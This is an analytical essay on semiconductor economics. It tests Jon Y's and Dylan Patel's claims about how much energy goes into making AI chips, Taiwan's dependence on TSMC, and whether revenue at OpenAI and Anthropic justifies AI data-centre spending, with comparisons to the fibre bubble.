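For AI processors this can't be right. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so running one at full power for five years takes about 30,700 kWh. If that were only 30% of its lifetime energy use, making it would take another 71,500 kWh. Dylan Patel said in 2024 that Nvidia had made nearly six million processors of this generation in two years. At 71,500 kWh each, making them would have taken about 215 TWh a year. Jon Y says that TSMC uses 7 to 8% of Taiwan's energy. If he means electricity, of which Taiwan uses roughly 280 TWh a year, that is about 21 TWh for everything TSMC makes on the island, a tenth of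 the 215 TWh his claim implies for these processors alone.

The same figures give a rough ceiling on production's share. If TSMC had used all its electricity for two years on those six million processors, each would have taken 7,000 kWh, or 19% of the total for making and running it. But they were a small part of TSMC's output. If their share of its electricity was close to the 7% of revenue that Jon Y gave for AI chips, each took about 500 kWh, under 2% of the total. Memory, packaging and raw materials would add to that, but even five times as much would leave production below a tenth. Counting the electricity for cooling and other equipment lowers the share further, since Dylan Patel puts the full draw of an H100 in a data centre at 1,200 to 1,400 watts.

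Jon Y's 70% figure is more plausible for a phone chip, which uses very little power and sits idle most of the day. His worry about Taiwan's electricity supply doesn't depend on that figure, because a fab needs its power in one place. He says TSMC asks the government for electricity, water and land more than for tax breaks, and he recalled that Taiwan diverted electricity from residential areas during one power shortage. TSMC now plans to build another 13 advanced chip and packaging plants on the island over the next few years.

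### If Taiwan's chips stopped

Those plants will also keep the world dependent on Taiwan, since TSMC plans only five or six abroad over the same period. When Dwarkesh Patel asked what would happen if nothing left the island, Jon Y said people worry about AI, but "you're not going to get your fridge" or your car either. Taiwan makes huge numbers of cheap chips on old nodes, and a carmaker can't finish a car without them. Chip Chatter, whose author studied semiconductor manufacturing, also argues that the older nodes are the key point and that American subsidies have mostly overlooked them. Dylan Patel said that a car contains more than 2,000 chips and that Taiwan makes 80% of the world's 28nm chips. The 80% figure looks high, given how many Chinese fabs make 28nm chips, but the argument would hold even if Taiwan's share were much lower.

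More money couldn't quickly replace that supply. Dylan Patel pointed out in 2026 that chipmaking machines contain chips from Taiwan, so a country that flew out TSMC's engineers would still struggle to equip new fabs for them.

Some people hope that this dependence protects Taiwan. Jon Y told Hear This Idea that TSMC should not be treated as a geopolitical bargaining chip, because in any conflict "it's the first thing to get blown up". That is a good reason to think nobody could capture TSMC in working order. It is a weaker argument against deterrence, because the prospect of losing the fabs might still make governments hesitate to start a war. Jon Y, who lives in Taiwan, also said that people there see TSMC as a source of national pride, and that in 2023 many were worried that America was stealing it.

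## Whether AI will earn enough to pay for its chips

Chipmakers have to believe two years in advance that AI companies will keep buying chips. When Dwarkesh Patel asked in October 2024 how much the AI industry had to earn by 2025 to keep growing, Dylan Patel said it didn't matter. Jon Y disagreed and said AI had to become "another smartphone-size opportunity".

### The dispute over revenue

Dylan Patel argued that AI revenue in 2025 and 2026 only had to justify the $10 billion or so spent in 2023 and early 2024. He thought OpenAI's GPT-4 had cost about $500 million to train and was bringing in billions a year. Investors then gave OpenAI $10 billion or more, and it was spending about that much on a successor. If the successor impressed people, he expected investors to put up $50–100 billion for the next model, long before the successor had earned back its cost. Jon Y's response to the $50–100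 billion was "Are you kidding me?" OpenAI announced a round of up to $40 billion in March 2025 and one of $110 billion in early 2026, so Patel was about right on the size but expected it a year too soon.

He also thought fear would keep the big technology companies spending. He compared their position to Pascal's wager, the argument that you should believe in God because wrongly disbelieving costs far more than wrongly believing. Suppose a company loses $U$ if AI pays off and it stayed out, and loses $O$ if it builds and AI doesn't pay off. If $q$ is the chance that AI pays off, building is the better bet when

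$$q > \frac{O}{U + O}$$

With made-up losses of $2 trillion for staying out and $200 billion for overbuilding, the company should build even if it thinks AI has only a 9% chance of paying off. If overbuilding would cost $1 trillion, the chance has to be above 33%. So the wager explains why companies keep spending when they expect to lose money, but it gets weaker as the spending grows.

Jon Y said that spending "can't last unless there's money coming in somewhere". He accepted that revenue arrives late, as it does for TSMC, which invests billions and then waits for a return. But he thought 2026 and 2027 would be the critical point for convincing chipmakers, and that this depended on whether there was money by 2024–25. Dylan Patel agreed that income had to come eventually, but they disagreed about how long investors would fund the spending until then.

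Patel has done better on that question so far. OpenAI and Anthropic together took in only about $5 billion in the third quarter of 2025. TSMC was already convinced by then. Jon Y himself told Stratechery in January 2025 that TSMC had arguably built too small a fab for N2 because it didn't expect much of the node, and was now turning to AI as fast as it could.

### If GPT-5 failed to impress

Jon Y's doubts centered on GPT-5. He said everything depended on it being good, and if it "sucks", or "looks like it doesn't blow people's socks off, this is all void". He thought it was already late, which Dylan Patel denied.

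OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. It beat the company's earlier models on coding and mathematics tests, but many users thought it was a smaller step than they had expected from the name. After some complained about losing GPT-4o, the model it replaced, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers within days. Aventine's *Newsletter / Issue No. 50* (2025) later described "a summer consumed by fears of an AI bubble".

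The spending went on anyway. CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem* projects that Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet will raise yearly spending on AI data centres from $217 billion in 2024 to roughly $650 billion in 2026. OpenAI's infrastructure plan reached $1.4 trillion, according to *Understanding the AI Bubble*. If Jon Y meant that the plan depended on GPT-5 amazing people, he was wrong, because GPT-5 did not amaze people and the plan survived.

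There are two ways to defend him, though the second doesn't help much. The first is that GPT-5 disappointed people without being bad, so the "sucks" version of his condition never came true. The second is that in 2024 "GPT-5" meant the next big jump in scale, which Dwarkesh Patel took to be 100 times the investment in GPT-4, and the product OpenAI eventually gave that name was probably much smaller. But GPT-4.5, which OpenAI called its largest model when it came out in February 2025, was closer to that jump, and it also got a lukewarm reception. OpenAI dropped it from its service for developers within five months.

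Jon Y mistakenly assumed that the whole industry depended on one release by one company. Investors had other reasons to keep funding AI, such as models that reason at length before answering and agents that write software. By 2026, Anthropic was earning more than OpenAI.

Something close to what he feared happened in late 2025, though. Dylan Patel told Dwarkesh Patel in 2026 that investors and lenders had begun to doubt that OpenAI could pay for the data centres it had ordered. Shares in Oracle and CoreWeave, two of the companies building them, fell, and for about four months suppliers refused to sign new deals with OpenAI. Investors ended the scare with the $110 billion round, which fits Dylan Patel's theory, but the suppliers' refusal shows that they do ask Jon Y's question.

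### A market the size of smartphones

Revenue has since grown very quickly. The figures below come from Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) and 凤凰网's *OpenAI第三季度营收首次达100亿美元，环比增长近50%* (2026), a Chinese summary of American press reports. The adjusted margins leave out some costs, such as staff pay in shares.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2025 | $1.4bn | about $3.8bn |
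| Revenue, second quarter of 2026 | $11.6bn | $6.7bn |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17bn | $10bn |
| Adjusted operating margin, third quarter of 2026 | 15% | −109% |

Together, Anthropic and OpenAI now take in $27 billion a quarter, or $108 billion a year. This total slightly overstates their revenue, because Anthropic counts all of the sales that cloud companies make on its behalf, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of these sales. The total also excludes what Google and others earn from AI.

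Jon Y didn't give a figure for his smartphone benchmark. Dwarkesh Patel suggested Apple's revenue of about $200 billion a year, which is closer to what the iPhone alone brings in. OpenAI and Anthropic bring in about half of that $200 billion, up from a tenth a year earlier. They each grew by nearly 50% in the latest quarter. Even at half that rate, they would pass $200 billion a year in the second quarter of 2027. They would need another year to match the whole smartphone market, which is perhaps $450 billion a year.

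Growth could slow by more than half. Anthropic's growth fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, and Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts cost it about $600 million between the two. OpenAI has won customers with "aggressive price cuts", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). People may well use far more AI without paying much more for it.

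The two companies' finances also differ widely. OpenAI spent about $2.09 for every dollar it took in, and Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, cites the Wall Street Journal's judgement that it "remains far off from profitability", though its losses are growing more slowly than its revenue. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million, which included $2 billion in charges for matching employees' donations to charity. Without those charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. So an AI company can sell its models for more than they currently cost to develop and run, though of these two only Anthropic does.

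Chipmakers receive none of this money. Dylan Patel said in 2024 that Apple had long supplied about 25% of TSMC's revenue, compared with Jon Y's figure of 20%. At 25%, Apple's share came to roughly $17 billion in 2023, or about 9% of iPhone revenue. AI companies spend a much larger share of their revenue on computing. Patel estimated in 2026 that Anthropic would need about $40 billion of computing to serve $60 billion of new revenue. Cloud companies and Nvidia keep part of that spending before TSMC is paid, but a dollar of AI revenue still pays for far more chips than a dollar of phone revenue.

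That is partly why TSMC already earns much more from high-performance computing than from smartphones, even though AI's users still pay these two companies only half as much as iPhone buyers pay Apple. The other reason is that technology companies and investors are buying chips before AI brings in the revenue to pay for them, so TSMC's sales don't show whether AI earns enough.

The spending also now exceeds the benchmark Jon Y used, the iPhone's revenue of about $200 billion a year. In 2024, that was close to what the four big companies spent on AI data centres. If they keep spending $650 billion a year on equipment that lasts five years, they will eventually need more than $650 billion a year in income from it, before paying for electricity or staff. Some of that income will come from their advertising and search businesses, and buildings last longer than five years, but revenue the size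 of the iPhone's would still not be enough.

### The fibre bubble

Jon Y cites the telecoms boom of the late 1990s as a precedent for a crash. IEEE ComSoc's *Big tech spending on AI data centers and infrastructure* (2025) reports that network companies spent over $100 billion covering the United States with fibre-optic cable between 1998 and 2000. Global Crossing, one of the best-known builders, was worth nearly $50 billion in 1999 and was bankrupt by January 2002. By the end of that year, 23 telecoms companies had failed, according to The Edge Singapore.

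He was thinking of the suppliers of optical components and MEMS (tiny moving parts made with chipmaking techniques). Investors had invested heavily in them because they expected the fibre boom to continue. The investment stopped in 2002 or 2003, and he said it had not revived since. He warned that a crash "could freeze AI for another two decades". He also expected the chief executives behind the spending to lose their jobs.

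"No revival" is too strong, because MEMS sensors and microphones went into billions of phones. But his figure of two decades fits optical switching fairly well. Switches that steer light with MEMS mirrors were popular during the boom, but they had no important use until around 2020, when Google began linking its AI processors with them.

Dylan Patel replied that "so much was built" during the boom, and that it takes a bubble to get real things built. Fibre supports his point, since a cable laid in 1999 could still carry traffic decades later. AI data centres are a weaker example because so much of the spending goes on processors. He estimated in 2024 that they make up about 80% of the cost of owning a large cluster, and companies usually expect them to last about five years. A crash would leave behind buildings, power connections and trained models, but much of the money would have gone into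 ageing chips.

The chips have held their value better than sceptics expected. The investor Michael Burry argued that AI processors are worth using for three years or less. Dylan Patel said in 2026 that an H100 costs about $1.40 an hour to own and run over five years, and that AI labs were signing new deals for two-year-old H100s at up to $2.40 an hour. But that price is due to a shortage, so it would probably fall if a crash ended the shortage.

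A 20-year freeze still looks unlikely. The fibre companies built for traffic that hadn't arrived, whereas OpenAI has more than 100 million paying users and AI companies can't get enough chips. After a crash, people could keep using existing models on existing machines, probably more cheaply, but the training of much larger models could stop for years.

### Who is lending the money

Dylan Patel had another reason to think this boom was different. Some of the most profitable companies in history were paying for it, and it was "not debt financed yet", whereas the telecoms companies had borrowed heavily.

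The five largest cloud companies will spend about $800 billion on plant and equipment in 2026, more than their businesses generate in cash, according to IEEE ComSoc's *The AI Infrastructure Build-Out*. They have to cover the difference by drawing on savings, issuing shares or borrowing. Lenders have less reason than shareholders to accept Pascal's wager, because a lender only gets its money back with interest if AI succeeds and may lose all of it if AI fails. Lenders therefore care about Jon Y's question of who is paying.

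Some of the money returns to the company that invested it. A cloud company invests in an AI developer, which uses the money to rent the cloud company's computers. IEEE ComSoc compares this to "a chain letter with an AI data center attached". That comparison goes too far, given how much outside customers now pay, but the circular funding is a good reason to look at those customers' payments separately from deals between AI companies and their suppliers.

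Shareholders are still putting in a lot of money. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November 2026, the largest share sale on record, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). It already had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September.

Anthropic has also committed to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on computing. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) puts the amount due in the next 12 months at $70 billion, slightly more than a year's revenue at the current rate. Anthropic can afford that, but paying the other $825 billion depends on growth. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports a further $150–175 billion of expected computing payments that the total doesn't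 include. These commitments aren't all debt, but if revenue fell, Anthropic would be in much the same position as a heavy borrower. Earlier in 2026, Dylan Patel had described it as the cautious company, which bought too little computing because it feared bankruptcy.

### AGI and the risks of AI

Many of the people paying for AI expect it to lead to AGI. Jon Y told Hear This Idea in 2023 that he didn't spend time on the subject, didn't know what the term meant and thought it "a moving goalpost". He put this down partly to living in Taiwan, away from Silicon Valley's hype. He said people at TSMC cared about finishing that year's chip and whether they could ship N3 and N2.

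The hosts then asked whether AI companies could earn enough from each new model to pay for the next. He said that question made much more sense. He also expected AI to help design chips and run fabs. One host suggested that this would be a useful bonus rather than an explosive feedback loop, and he agreed, comparing it to meeting an annual work target.

He discussed AI again in two interviews with TaiwanPlus in late 2025. TaiwanPlus lists AI hype, humanoid robots and the value of "tech optimism" among the first interview's topics. The second, *How Big and How Soon?*, is about whether AI is a bubble and who would lose money if it burst.

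Jon Y has no known position on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend) or on whether AI could cause a catastrophe. His doubts about AGI don't imply a position on either, since people who dislike the term disagree widely about AI's dangers.
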